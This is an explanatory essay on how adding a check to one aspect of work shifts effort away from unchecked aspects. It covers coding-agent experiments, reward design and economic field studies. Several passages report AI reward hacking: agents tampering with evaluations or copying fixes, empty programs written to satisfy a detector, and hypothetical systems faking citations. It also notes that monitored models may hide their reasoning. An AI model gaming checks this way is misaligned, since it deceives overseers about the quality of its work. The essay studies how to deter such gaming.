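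## What happens when coding agents get a further check?

The judges in those experiments made mistakes that a model could learn to exploit. But ordinary software can count some properties of code exactly, such as the number of branches in a function or the number of lines that no test runs. Researchers can therefore add a check without adding a fallible judge, then measure what happens to the properties the check doesn't cover.

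### Measuring the code as the agent writes it

*Metrics-in-the-Loop* (Chapados, Gagné and Dziri, 2026) gave agents such measurements while they worked. The agents ran on four models: GPT-6 Luna, Claude Haiku 5.5 and two open-weight models, GLM-5.3 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Except in one group that received no messages, each agent received one message after every turn in which it changed code. Some agents received a complexity report, which named the changed functions with a cyclomatic complexity above 6. Others received a coverage report, which named the changed functions with new or edited lines that the agent's own tests didn't run, and others received both reports. A control group received only a reminder with the same general advice about readable and well-tested code, but no measurements.

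The agents rebuilt Python libraries from specifications (the Commit0 benchmark), extended their own programs in stages (SlopCodeBench), or updated published projects to their next release (SWE-EVO). Hidden tests then scored the finished code. To measure structure, the researchers adapted SlopCodeBench's erosion index, which is the share of a program's mass in functions with a complexity above 10. A function's mass is its complexity times the square root of its length.

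The table shows the results on SlopCodeBench. The last three columns give the difference from the reminder-only group, so a negative number means less erosion.

| Model | Erosion with reminder only | No message | Complexity report | Coverage report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 0.43 | +0.20 | −0.43 | +0.07 |
| GLM | 0.53 | +0.18 | −0.53 | +0.06 |
| Haiku | 0.05 | +0.38 | −0.05 | +0.01 |
| Luna | 0.70 | +0.13 | −0.69 | +0.11 |

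The complexity report removed nearly all the erosion that remained under the reminder. On Commit0 it removed about half for three models and 86% for Luna. On SWE-EVO the changes were tiny, because most of the final code existed before the agent started. Without the reminder group, the complexity report would seem to have reduced Haiku's erosion by about 0.43, but the reminder's general advice alone accounts for 0.38 of that.

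Erosion is calculated from the same quantity that the complexity report measures, so its fall shows only that the agents followed the report. Evidence about displacement has to come from aspects the report doesn't cover, most importantly correctness. With both reports, the average hidden-test score changed by +3.1 points on Commit0, −1.7 on SlopCodeBench and +2.7 on SWE-EVO, and all three confidence intervals include zero.

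Agents given both reports may still have done slightly worse on SlopCodeBench. In a joint statistical model of the test results, their odds of passing were 0.82 times those of the reminder group, which would lower a 75% pass rate to about 71%. When unfinished runs were counted as failures, the difference became a clear loss of 4.0 points. The complexity report alone changed the SlopCodeBench score by only +0.3 points, so any drop seems to come from giving agents both reports.

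### Simpler code or smaller functions?

An agent can lower its erosion score without removing any branches. For example, a 49-line function with 12 branches has a complexity of 13, and all of its mass counts towards erosion. If the agent splits those branches evenly among three functions, each has a complexity of 5 and none of the mass counts.

Chapados and colleagues therefore repeated the measurement, treating every function called from only one place as part of its caller. On Commit0, 3% to 46% of the difference in erosion remained, depending on the model and the reports it received. On SlopCodeBench, 8% to 18% remained for DeepSeek, GLM and Luna, but most of Haiku's small difference remained. Much of the improvement thus came from splitting functions. The exact share is uncertain because the procedure also merged functions that the agents would have written anyway.

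Splitting a long function makes it easier to read and test if each step gets its own name, but splitting it at arbitrary points only satisfies the measure. In a manual review of the 20 largest reductions from DeepSeek and GLM, 17 had divided the code into named, testable concepts. Splitting also can't explain the 14% to 21% fall in the total number of branches for DeepSeek, GLM and Luna on SlopCodeBench. On Commit0, the total hardly changed for DeepSeek and GLM.

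On SlopCodeBench, other measures that the agents never saw mostly improved too. The same three models wrote less verbose code, and the hidden tests ran more of it, although for Luna test coverage rose only when the agent got the complexity report alone. The further check therefore seems to have improved unchecked qualities rather than drawn effort away from them. It is less clear whether simpler functions help whoever changes the code next, since Patel and colleagues found that differences in complexity didn't predict how successfully agents could extend the code.

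### When a coverage report made the structure worse

The coverage report on its own raised erosion on SlopCodeBench by an average of 0.057. This is displacement in the strict sense, because the agents had the same models, tasks and general advice as the reminder group. They acted on the report, since the functions in it gained test coverage far more often than in the reminder group. The specific target of zero untested lines may have distracted them from the vaguer advice about structure.

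The coverage report cancelled only part of the reminder's benefit, about a third for DeepSeek and GLM and about four-fifths for Luna, so these agents still wrote less eroded code than agents with no messages. Hidden-test scores barely changed. Adding the complexity report removed the problem, and with both reports erosion never rose above 0.022.

The two reports did compete on Commit0, where each run had a fixed budget of 2 million tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes). When agents received the coverage report as well as the complexity report, a smaller share of the functions flagged for complexity ended up under the limit. The share fell from 46% to 23% for DeepSeek, from 58% to 35% for GLM, from 86% to 66% for Haiku, and from 94% to 90% for Luna. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's terms, the two tasks were substitutes, at least while the budget was tight.

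None of this involved training. The messages affected what an agent wrote next but did not change the model, so no agent could learn over thousands of attempts which edits satisfy the measure with the least effort. Training with a reward for low complexity would give a model that chance, and arbitrary splitting would be an obvious method for it to discover.

### Repairing whatever an analyser finds

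*Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) tested a similar kind of feedback on four models, including Claude Opus 5.5. In each round, programs that look for style and security faults reported up to three faults, and the model revised its code. The procedure kept a revision only if the visible tests still passed and the number of faults fell. This reduced maintainability faults per thousand lines by 61% to 64% compared with a single attempt.

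Repeated revision uses several model calls, so Kadam also compared it with generating four answers and keeping the one with the fewest faults among those that passed the visible tests. Revision left about half as many faults, but a separate model judge rated the revised code lower than the selected code for readability and maintainability on all four models. Kadam treats this as a sign of gaming. However, the judge rated the revised code higher than a single attempt on three of the four models, so the feedback did improve the code by the judge's ratings, though much less than the fault count suggests.

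Revision may have made the code slightly less correct. On DeepSWE, a set of tasks in whole software projects, Opus 5.5's success rate fell from 75.2% with one attempt to 66.2% with revision. Most of the other models' changes were small enough to be chance, but the rate fell for 11 of the 13 models tested, which would rarely happen by chance alone. On recent programming contests, none of the four main models showed a clear difference.

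Few studies measure side effects of this kind. Kadam reviewed 628 studies of methods for improving AI-written code, and only 70 of them measured any aspect of quality other than the one the method was meant to improve.

### Adding quality to the training reward

In *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025) compare training on tests with training on a different reward, which the studies of code discussed earlier did not do. They trained Qwen coding models of three sizes with a reward for passing tests, a reward for code in which an automatic detector found no faults, or a weighted average of the two. One set of tasks involved database queries, and the detector looked for ways a malicious user could insert commands. Another set consisted of programming puzzles, and the detector looked for maintainability faults such as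 missing type annotations (labels that say what kind of data a function expects). The table gives the results for the 7-billion-parameter model.

| Reward used in training | Database tasks: correct | Database tasks: no security fault | Puzzles: correct | Puzzles: no maintainability fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 65% | 88% | 59% | 16% |
| Tests | 87% | 6% | 67% | 15% |
| Detector | 64% | 100% | 56% | 94% |
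| Tests and detector | 86% | 100% | 67% | 92% |

On the database tasks, training on tests alone made the code more often correct but almost always insecure. The number of programs without a security fault fell from 75 to 5 out of 85. The share of such programs also fell for the two smaller models, from 54% to 5% and from 46% to 8%. The other two rewards produced no such fall, so training in general can't be the cause. This is strong evidence of displacement. The most likely explanation is that pasting a user's input straight into a query is an easy way to get the right result, so rewarding right results made the practice more common.

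On the puzzles, training on tests neglected maintainability but didn't reduce it. Adding the detector raised maintainability from 15% to 92% with no loss of correctness, perhaps because type annotations take little effort. On a third set of tasks, covering a wider range of security faults, training on tests lowered the share of secure programs only from 39% to 35% for the 7-billion-parameter model, so the damage depends heavily on the task.

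The same detector supplied the reward in the last two rows and produced the scores, so the scores of 92% and above may partly reflect code written to suit the detector. It was a held-out check only for the untrained model and the one trained on tests, and those two rows show the displacement. Yao and colleagues did not use human reviewers or a different detector to check whether the code that earned the quality reward was really better.

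In early experiments with the detector alone and no reward for correctness, the model learned to write empty programs or only comments, which gave the detector nothing to flag. For this reason, *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), a survey, recommends rewarding secondary goals only when the code runs correctly, if possible. *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes a less strict arrangement, in which completing the task has the highest weight and smaller terms penalise habits such as repetitive text.

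Kadam's results on combined rewards are encouraging. Two Gemma models trained with a reward based on both tests and analyser faults wrote code with about a third fewer maintainability faults than the untrained versions did, given the same number of attempts. The model judge rated one model's code higher after training and the other's about the same. Correctness on an older benchmark fell for one model and rose for the other, but it did not clearly change for either on recent contests. Kadam did not train a version on tests alone, so we don't know how much the analyser part of the reward contributed.

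Developers already train products with such rewards. Cursor, which makes a code editor, trained its Composer 2 model with extra rewards for coding style and communication, according to *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026). During training, the model began to leave long passages of reasoning in code comments, or to use no tools except the terminal. Cursor monitored for such habits and occasionally added rewards to deal with them. It doesn't say whether an earlier reward caused the habits, so they could be displacement or could have appeared anyway.

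Composer 2's developers also changed the training algorithm to stop style from becoming too important. Standard GRPO divides the differences between attempts' scores by the spread of those scores. When every attempt at a task is equally correct, this division magnifies the small differences in behaviour that remain, so the developers removed it.

### Checking how an agent got its pass

Tests look only at the finished code, so an agent can pass them by copying an existing fix or interfering with the evaluation. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team first made this harder, for instance by removing later versions of a project from its history. During training, the team then recorded each agent's commands, network use and edits. A monitor searched these records for suspicious patterns and reduced the reward when it found one. From time to time, a reviewing agent examined recent attempts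 and added new patterns to the list. (Monitoring of this kind carries a risk that models learn to hide their reasoning.)

The table gives averages over three benchmarks for a Qwen model trained with and without the monitor.

| Result | Without the monitor | With the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the tests, nothing suspicious found | 40.22% | 60.53% |
| Passed the tests, suspicious pattern found | 28.57% | 0.56% |
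| All passes | 68.79% | 61.09% |

With the monitor, total passes fell by almost 8 points while clean passes rose by 20, so anyone who looked only at the test results would have preferred the model trained without it. Without the monitor, the clean pass rate dropped sharply late in training, even though the tests could still accept a high share of solutions. This didn't happen with the monitor. The added check seems to have replaced shortcuts with real work, which is the opposite of displacement.

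That conclusion depends on the monitor's labels for which passes were clean. The same monitor had penalised the model during training, so it wasn't a held-out check. If the model found a shortcut missing from the list, passes that used it would count as clean. The regular reviews make this less likely, but they were also part of training. A stronger test would have independent reviewers read a sample of the passes labelled clean from both runs.

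The paper's introduction attributes the improvement jointly to the monitor and a filter that removes badly specified training tasks, but the table compares runs with and without the monitor. In a separate experiment, the filter improved results on two benchmarks and made little difference on a third. The filter also showed that tasks no attempt had solved were much more likely to have unclear instructions or mismatched tests. Repeated failure on a task may therefore be due to a bad check rather than the task's difficulty.

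A model could stop cheating altogether and still write poor repairs, and neither experiment measured whether the code was readable or easy to maintain. The team acknowledges that a pass-or-fail reward can't distinguish a repair that removes the cause of a bug from a workaround that hides its symptoms.

Records of agents' behaviour also indicate which shortcuts still worked after the team had secured the environment. Attempts that retrieved an existing solution passed 72% of the time, compared with 60% for all attempts. Attempts that tampered with the evaluation passed only 41% of the time, although agents may have tried this mainly when they were already stuck. The team went on to monitor behaviour because securing the environment had left at least one effective shortcut open.

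### Judging a web page by using it

A web page can run without errors and still look bad or have buttons that do nothing. To train models to build pages, the team first used judges that read the code and looked at screenshots. The models learned to write longer and longer code, which raised the scores the judges gave. The team then built a judge that clicks through the page in a browser, fills in forms, and scores recordings of what happens. Models trained with this judge got higher test scores, and the length of their code stayed stable.

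The browser judge directly observes behaviour that the other judges had to infer, so extra code doesn't help unless it changes what the page does. In another experiment, the team generated four answers per task and used the judge to select examples for further training. Scores from human evaluators rose from 78 to 84. These scores are better evidence than the judge's own because they came from people, but they cover only what users can see. A page that works well could still have code that the next programmer can't follow.

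The team's figures for the screenshot judges also show how an evaluator can be good enough for ranking models but not for rewarding answers in training. The judges ranked eight models in nearly the same order as people did, with correlations of 0.81 to 0.91, but they agreed with people on only 34% to 41% of individual pairs of answers. Many errors average out when models are ranked, whereas a training reward is applied to individual answers.

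### Must a verifier keep changing?

The team concludes that no fixed reward can remain effective as models improve, so developers must keep rebuilding their verifiers. The late drop in clean passes without the monitor is a clear example of a fixed reward that stopped working. The experiment supports monitoring, but it doesn't show that the monitor needed updating, because the team didn't train a model with a monitor whose list of patterns stayed the same.

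Rice's theorem, cited in a footnote, doesn't establish the claim. It implies that no program can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether that program behaves as intended, but this holds equally whether a weak or a strong model wrote the program. A verifier can also avoid the problem by rejecting anything it can't confirm. Proof checkers do this, and their rules can stay fixed however capable the model is. The claim is more convincing for test suites and model judges, which have gaps that a better model can find.

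A fixed reward can also stop being useful even when the model isn't gaming it. If every attempt passes, GRPO has no differences in reward to learn from. The developer may then be able to keep the same verifier and just use harder tasks.

Changing a verifier can also make it worse. The team used an agent to evaluate large programs written from scratch, and wrote five versions of its instructions. The agent picked the best of several programs 57.9% of the time with the first version and 67.4% with the fourth. The fifth version added more rules and prohibitions, and the rate fell to 59.6%.

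Frequent changes to the verifier also make progress harder to measure. *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation* (2026) uses a code analyser as one of its rewards and keeps the analyser's version and rules fixed, so that the same code earns the same reward throughout training. If a developer updates the training verifier, a rising score could mean better code or a more lenient check. The developer could tell which by keeping a separate held-out check unchanged.

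## What happened when governments and schools checked one aspect of people's work?

Economists have measured how the unchecked aspects of people's work changed when tax offices, customs services and schools added a check on one aspect. When the gain on the checked aspect and the loss on the others are in the same unit, such as money, dividing the loss by the gain gives the share of the gain lost to displacement. A share of 0% means there was no loss on the unchecked aspects, 100% means the loss cancelled out the gain, and more than 100% means the check made things worse overall.

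### Revenue and costs in Ecuador

Companies in Ecuador pay tax on their profit, which is revenue minus costs. In 2011 and 2012, the tax authority compared the revenue that companies had reported with records from their customers, banks, credit card companies and customs. It sent almost 8,000 notices to companies that had reported too little, asking for corrected returns. Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal (2017) studied how the companies responded in *Dodging the Taxman*. The returns covered past years, so companies could change what they reported but not what they had done.

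Companies that knew the size of the discrepancy and raised their reported revenue added an average of 93 cents for each dollar of it. Those that received a notice without a figure added only 36 cents per dollar. Across all the notices, companies also raised their reported costs by 96 cents for every dollar of added revenue. For companies that knew the figure, taxable profit rose by about 4 cents per dollar of discrepancy.

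The authority had outside records for only some costs, and it could not tell whether the rest were real without an expensive audit. Some may have been real. Before the notices, 26% of all returns reported lower costs than the outside records did. Carrillo and colleagues explain that the authority looks for low profits relative to revenue, so a company that wants to declare $10,000 of profit attracts less attention if it reports $100,000 of revenue than if it reports $1 million. A company that has to admit to more revenue may then claim real costs that it had left out.

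Companies most often adjusted "Other Administrative Costs", a category that is hard to verify, and the profit rate on the added business was unrelated to the rate they had reported before. Carrillo and colleagues conclude that at least some of the added costs were probably fake rather than honest corrections. The 96% therefore measures how much of the check's effect the companies cancelled, and the share of the added costs that was false could be lower.

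The authority didn't choose the companies at random, so the study compares each company's returns before and after the notice. Companies without a notice almost never amended their returns in the same period, which makes other causes unlikely.

The notices raised so little money mainly because most companies ignored them. If every company notified about its 2009 or 2010 return had matched the authority's revenue figure and changed nothing else, tax collection would have risen by $193 million. Only 10% to 20% of notified companies filed a corrected return, and for those companies the figure would have been about $23 million. The notices actually brought in about $2 million, and higher reported costs account for most of the difference between those last two amounts.

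### Smaller shipments to the Philippines

In 1990, the Philippines required private inspectors to value goods from nine Asian countries before they left port. Shipments worth less than $5,000 were exempt, so importers avoided duty by splitting large shipments or understating the value of their goods. The government lowered the limit to $2,500 in May and $500 in November. *Can Enforcement Backfire?* (Yang, 2008) compares imports from these countries with imports from countries outside the programme. The table gives shares of total import value.

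| Type of shipment | Inspected countries, before | Inspected countries, after | Other countries, before | Other countries, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worth $500 to $5,000 | 5.1% | 3.7% | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| To an export processing zone | 4.9% | 9.1% | 5.2% | 5.7% |

Export processing zones are areas where licensed manufacturers can import materials without paying duty. Shipments to them were exempt from inspection, and importers could divert the goods to the domestic market. After weighting each kind of good from each country by its earlier trade, Yang estimates that the new limits reduced the share of small shipments by 1.7 percentage points and raised the share of shipments to the zones by 2.7. Taken at face value, the increase was about 160% of the reduction, so it more than offset the gain.

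The combined use of all the observed methods rose by 1 point, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of about 1.5 points to a rise of about 3.5. This estimate is too uncertain to distinguish full displacement from a modest drop in duty avoidance. Some of the shift may also have been legal, since a manufacturer could move its factory into a zone and qualify for the exemption. But Yang could not observe every way of avoiding duty, so the true displacement may have been larger.

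Yang also estimates that the lower limits recovered $21.9 million in duty on small shipments but lost $33.3 million, about 152% of that amount, through the shift to the zones. Inspection fees brought the net loss to $36.8 million. The extra inspections cost $28 million, so the policy would have lost money even if nobody had changed methods.

A check can backfire in this way when the alternative is expensive to start using but cheap to continue. In Yang's model, an importer who owes duty T and smuggles a fraction s of the goods gains

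T·s − c·s² − F

where c determines how fast the costs of smuggling rise and F is a fixed cost, such as setting up a company in a zone. The best fraction is T/2c, which gives a gain of T²/4c − F.

A check that makes splitting shipments more costly can increase smuggling by one importer and reduce it by another. Suppose that splitting shipments has c = 10 and no fixed cost, while using a zone has c = 8 and F = 1. An importer with T = 10 gains 2.5 by splitting shipments and about 2.1 by using a zone, so it splits shipments and smuggles 50% of its goods. If the government's check raises c for splitting to 20, the gain from splitting falls to 1.25, and the importer moves to the zone, where it smuggles 62.5%. A smaller importer with T = 5 would lose by using the zone because of the fixed cost, so it keeps splitting shipments, and the fraction it smuggles falls from 25% to 12.5%.

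Yang found more displacement where more duty was at stake, as the model predicts. Goods with higher tariffs and larger import volumes shifted to the zones more. For paper products, a tariff 10 percentage points higher would have shifted another 1.6% of imports by value. If importers had only wanted to avoid inspection delays, the tariff should have made no difference.

### Audits of village roads in Indonesia

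In *Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007), most of the gain from auditing seems to have survived. The study covered 608 Indonesian villages that were about to surface a road with public money. Villages usually had about a 4% chance of a government audit, but officials in randomly chosen villages learned before construction began that auditors would definitely come. Engineers later dug samples from the roads, and surveyors asked about local prices and wages, to estimate what each road had really cost. The study counted the difference between this estimate and the village's accounts as missing spending.

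Missing spending on roads averaged 27.7% in villages that weren't promised an audit and 19.2% in villages that were. Across several versions of the analysis, Olken estimates that the audits reduced missing spending by about 8 percentage points. The auditors didn't check who got jobs on the roads. The audits made relatives of village officials about 8 points more likely to have paid work on the road, and relatives of the project's head about 14 points more likely. Of all surveyed households, 30% had such work.

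Olken calls the evidence of corrupt hiring suggestive. If officials facing an audit had hired relatives because they trusted them to work hard, they should also have favoured people with many social ties in the village, and there was no clear sign that they did.

A rough calculation suggests that the extra jobs for relatives cancelled only a small part of the gain from the audits. The audits prevented about $700 per project from going missing. Unskilled labour on the road cost about $1,300 out of an average project's $8,900. If relatives' share of the wages rose in line with their share of the jobs, the audits shifted about $100 to them. Even if the relatives did no work for that money, the village would have lost only about 15% of the gain. The loss was probably smaller if they did their jobs, although they may have been paid more than other workers.

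Officials did not switch to some other unchecked ways of taking money. They could inflate either the prices or the quantities in their accounts. Without audits, they reported prices accurately and inflated quantities, which are harder to verify, and the audits did not lead them to inflate prices instead. In another part of the experiment, villagers received hundreds of invitations to the meetings where officials explained their spending. Missing labour spending fell substantially, probably because workers had a personal reason to watch wages. Missing spending on materials such as sand and gravel didn't change, so officials who took less from wages apparently didn't take more from materials to make up for it.

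### Published scores for nursing homes

In April 2002, the US government began publishing quality scores for nursing homes in six states, and in November it expanded the policy nationwide. *Multitasking, Information Disclosure, and Product Quality* (Lu, 2012) found that quality improved on the aspects with published scores and got worse on the others. It found no evidence that homes had reduced staffing or other resources, which suggests that they moved effort from the unscored aspects to the scored ones.

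A companion paper, Lu's *How Do Nonprofits Respond to Quality Disclosure?*, compares homes in the six states with homes elsewhere before and after April 2002. The share of residents with bladder or bowel problems fell by about 1 percentage point from an average of 4.6%. The share confined to bed also fell, but three other published measures didn't clearly change. Inspectors check homes against about 190 standards and issue a citation for each failure. After publication began, they issued an average of 1.2 more citations per inspection.

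The increase came from areas such as residents' quality of life and the home's administration, while citations for unpublished aspects of care hardly changed. Lu suggests that some work that improves a published score, such as helping residents to move about, also improves other care, and that this offset the loss of staff time. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's terms, published and unpublished care were partly complements, while published care and administration were substitutes. Inspectors in the six states may have become stricter, but that would probably have raised citations for care too.

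We can't calculate a share of the gain here, because nobody knows how to weigh citations against residents' health. Lu warns that overall quality may have risen if the published aspects matter most to residents' health. The size of the effect is also disputed, since an analysis of data from 1999 to 2005 found that publication was generally unrelated to the quality of homes.

People can also shift their effort to the time when they are being checked. *Government Monitoring of Health Care Quality* (Chen and Dillender, 2025) finds that nursing homes improve staffing and care for an inspection, and that nearly all of the improvement disappears once the inspection ends.

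### Teachers' bonuses in Kenya and India

The dispute over paying teachers for test results, which Holmstrom and Milgrom used as an example, has since led to randomised experiments. In *Teacher Incentives* (2010), Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer studied Kenyan primary schools that offered teachers prizes based on their pupils' exam scores. Scores rose on the exams that counted towards the prizes but not on other exams. Teachers held more exam preparation sessions but didn't set more homework or come to school more often.

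Muralidharan and Sundararaman's *Teacher Performance Pay* (2011) reports a better result from the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh, where teachers could earn bonuses for improving pupils' scores in mathematics and language. After two years, pupils in schools with bonuses scored 0.27 standard deviations higher in mathematics and 0.17 higher in language than pupils in schools without them. They also scored 0.11 higher in science and 0.18 higher in social studies, which didn't count towards the bonuses. The average gain in these two subjects was about two-thirds of the average gain in mathematics and language, although standard deviations on different tests aren't strictly comparable.

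Teachers in Kenya neglected unrewarded work rather than cutting back on it. In India, learning the subjects tied to teachers' pay probably helped children learn the others, since a child who reads better can learn more from a science book. Practising the format of one exam helps little with another. Teachers in India ran practice tests too, but they also reported giving extra lessons and more homework. The experiments differ in too many ways to show that this caused the difference in results.

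### When does displacement cancel the whole gain?

Displacement was nearly complete in Ecuador because tax depends on profit, so companies could cancel each extra dollar of reported revenue by reporting an extra dollar of costs. In Indonesia, hiring relatives was a poor replacement for theft because an official gains much less from giving a cousin a job than from pocketing the money. Displacement should therefore be greatest when people can recover everything they lost to the check by changing what is not checked.

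The same reasoning applies to the complexity reports for coding agents in the previous section. An agent could lower the complexity score by splitting a function, much as extra costs lowered the tax bill. A limit on the whole program's complexity would be harder to satisfy this way.

Carrillo and colleagues propose a similar remedy for taxes, in which companies could deduct only costs that are easy to verify. Similarly, an evaluator could give an AI research report credit only for claims that come with a passage the evaluator can check. Both rules would also penalise legitimate costs and claims that are hard to verify, such as a genuine legal expense or a sound argument that no single passage supports.

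Whether people get around a check also depends on how much it costs them to do so. Yang's small importer had a way around the new limit, but too little at stake to justify the cost. A check that is expensive to get around can work well until the rewards for avoiding it grow, so evidence from a small trial may not hold when the stakes are higher.

### What carries over to trained models

In Ecuador, the alternative was obvious to any accountant, whereas a model usually has to stumble on a trick during training before the reward can reinforce it. In two of the eight runs with planted biases described earlier, the model never found the trick. But a model makes many thousands of attempts, while most of these companies had little practice in answering such notices. In Yang's terms, finding a trick is a fixed cost, because once a model has learned it in training, every copy can use it. Models may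 therefore be more likely than people to shift to tricks that are hard to find but easy to repeat.

Another difference is that most Ecuadorian companies ignored their notices, whereas training changes a model whenever its attempts receive different rewards. This could make a check more effective on the aspect it covers, but also make any displacement larger.

People have other reasons to do good work. Few Indonesian village officials were prosecuted, but auditors read their findings aloud at public meetings, and the audits had the most effect where the village head faced an election within two years. A model has no reputation among neighbours, professional pride or fear of prison unless training supplies something similar. Examples of conscientious work might do this, and so might penalties for shortcuts that a monitor detects. Good motives may not be enough, however. Nonprofit nursing homes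 received fewer citations overall than commercial ones, but Lu found that they responded to the published scores in the same way.

Displacement should be easier to measure in models than in people. Yang had to compare countries affected by the new limits with countries that weren't, and assume that both groups' trade would otherwise have changed in the same way. A developer can train two otherwise identical copies of a model, one with the added check and one without, and repeat the experiment to see how much the results vary by chance. The developer can also keep every output and later measure aspects of it that nobody had thought of, whereas Yang could study only the methods that left a trace in customs records.

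The gain and the loss are still as hard to measure on one scale as they were for nursing homes. In Yao and colleagues' database tasks, for example, training on tests made programs correct more often but secure far less often. Whether the gain was worth the loss depends on how much harm a wrong answer does compared with a break-in, which varies by user.

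## Can random or hidden checks protect what is not routinely checked?

Philippine importers could avoid inspection because they knew in advance which shipments were exempt. If an evaluator chooses at random what to check, nobody knows beforehand which part of the work is safe to fake.

Suppose an AI system writes a report with ten citations. Faking a citation saves 0.5 units of effort, approval is worth 10 units, and the evaluator withholds approval after catching a single fake. The evaluator checks one citation at random. If the check always detects a fake, a report with k fakes has a k in 10 chance of losing approval. The expected loss is k units and the saving is 0.5k, so the system is better off faking none. If the check detects only 40% of fakes, the expected loss falls to 0.4k, and the system does best by faking all ten.

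Two such checks, on different citations, restore the deterrent. A system that fakes one citation loses 0.8 on average. A system that fakes all ten escapes both checks with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, so it loses 6.4 on average to save 5.

More generally, let n be the number of citations, m the number of checks, d the chance that a check detects a fake, s the saving per fake and V the value of approval. With more than one check, each further fake adds less to the chance of being caught than the one before, so faking everything is the hardest plan to deter. Random checks therefore deter all faking if

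V·[1 − (1 − d)ᵐ] > n·s

The number of citations affects how many checks are needed only through the total saving, n·s. If approval is worth twice that saving and d is 40%, two checks are enough for a report of any length. For a deep research report with 113 links, two checks take 20 minutes, compared with 19 hours to check every link.

The two checks deter fakes but find few of them. If the long report contained one bad link, the evaluator would catch it less than 1% of the time, so most honest mistakes would remain. False alarms also weaken the deterrent, because an honest system risks losing approval too. If each check wrongly flags 10% of good citations, the gain from honesty in the ten-citation example is 10 × (0.81 − 0.36) = 4.5, and faking is again the better choice. A third check raises the gain to 5.13, but an honest report would then fail 27% of the time.

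The formula also assumes that each check has an independent 40% chance of catching a fake. If the judge always misses one kind of fake, d is zero for a system that has found that kind.

### Choosing which aspect to check

An evaluator can also use what the system says about its own work. In *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion*, Glazer and Rubinstein (2004) study a speaker who wants a listener to accept a request. The request has two aspects, which the speaker knows and can lie about but can't change. The listener can check only one of them and wants to make as few wrong decisions as possible.

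Random choice doesn't always help. Suppose a request has two aspects, each with a score between 0 and 1, all combinations are equally likely, and the request deserves acceptance if the scores add up to at least 1. A listener who ignores the speaker and checks one fixed aspect is wrong at least a quarter of the time. Tossing a coin to decide which of the speaker's two claims to check does no better. The best rule is to ask the speaker for an aspect that scores at least two-thirds and check that one, which reduces the error rate to a sixth.

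A coin toss can help when neither aspect is informative alone. In another of their examples, a lawyer argues that two witnesses contradict each other, and the judge has time to investigate only one. Suppose each testimony can take ten equally likely forms, so the witnesses agree in 10 of 100 combinations. The judge asks the lawyer what each witness said, tosses a coin to choose one, and accepts the argument if that testimony is as the lawyer described. This catches half of the false claims, so the error rate is 5%. Without randomness, no rule gets below 9%. But if the lawyer has to show that the witnesses agree, a coin toss doesn't help, and the judge does best to reject every such claim.

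Glazer and Rubinstein prove that any rule must make some errors. Consider one report with sound citations and a sound argument, one with only sound citations, and one with only a sound argument. Either bad report can make the same claims as the good one. Whatever the evaluator does in response, the good report fails or at least one bad one passes, so the three error probabilities add up to at least 1. Always checking the citations lets in every report with only sound citations, while tossing a coin to decide whether to check the citations or the argument lets in half of each bad kind.

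If the two kinds of bad report are equally common, a fixed check and a coin toss give the same average error. The coin toss works better when a system can choose which aspect to fake, because under a fixed check every faker would fake the unchecked aspect.

### When one random check reveals everything

In *Strategic Communication with Minimal Verification*, Carroll and Egorov (2019) ask when a single check can reveal every aspect of what is being evaluated. For example, a firm wants to know a job candidate's skill in both mathematics and coding but can give only one test. The candidate wants the firm to believe that the total of the two skills is as high as possible.

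Their solution is to let the candidate set the odds of each test. The firm asks what share of the candidate's total skill is in mathematics and gives the mathematics test with that probability. An honest candidate with 6 in mathematics and 2 in coding says 75%. The firm can then infer the other score from either test and get the correct total of 8. If the candidate falsely claims equal skills, each test has a 50% chance, and the firm infers a total of 12 from the mathematics test or 4 from the coding test. The average is still 8, so the candidate gains nothing by lying.

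This works because the candidate's payoff is the sum of the payoffs for each aspect. With two aspects, a single random check can reveal both only if the payoff for seeming good at both is no more than the sum of the payoffs for seeming good at each alone.

Suppose an evaluator gives 10 points to a report with sound citations and a sound argument, 6 to a report with only one of these, and 0 to a report caught in a false claim. A system with good citations and a weak argument gets 6 if it admits the weakness. If it claims both are sound, it gets 10 when the evaluator checks the citations and 0 when it checks the argument, which averages 5 if a coin toss decides which to check. Admitting the weakness scores higher on average because the 10 points for claiming both are less than the 6 + 6 points for claiming each one alone.

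Suppose a report with one sound aspect now earns only 3. To deter a system with a bad argument from claiming that both aspects are sound, the evaluator can check the citations no more than 30% of the time. The evaluator then checks the argument at least 70% of the time, so a system with bad citations can claim both are sound and expect at least 7. No checking odds can deter both lies, because the 10 earned by a report that passes as fully sound is more than 3 + 3. If only a fully sound report earns anything, as with a pass-or-fail approval, a system with one weak aspect has nothing to lose by lying.

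In the audit example, approval was also all or nothing, yet one reliable check deterred faking because the system could have done the honest work with modest effort. Random checks are therefore better at deterring shortcuts than at exposing a system that can't do the work at all. Carroll and Egorov take the payoffs as given, but a developer can change them, for example by giving partial credit to a report that labels its argument incomplete.

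The speaker also has to know how good its own work is. Carroll and Egorov note that if any mismatch brings the maximum penalty, a speaker who is slightly wrong about its own skills can leave the listener with a wildly wrong impression. Letting the speaker choose the odds is less fragile, but a model that hasn't detected an error in one of its citations still can't direct the evaluator to it.

### Keeping the weights secret

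An evaluator who measures every aspect of the work can still hide how much each one counts. Bentham argued as early as 1830 that candidates for the civil service would study the whole syllabus if they couldn't predict the examination. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, work out when the benefits of such secrecy outweigh its drawbacks.

In their model, a worker has two tasks and knows which is easier, but the employer doesn't. The employer wants effort on both. If the employer announces rates that pay a fixed amount per unit of measured performance, it can't get both kinds of worker to do some of each task, even by offering a choice of contracts. The employer can instead announce two possible sets of rates and toss a coin to decide between them. The worker chooses how to divide the effort before learning the result.

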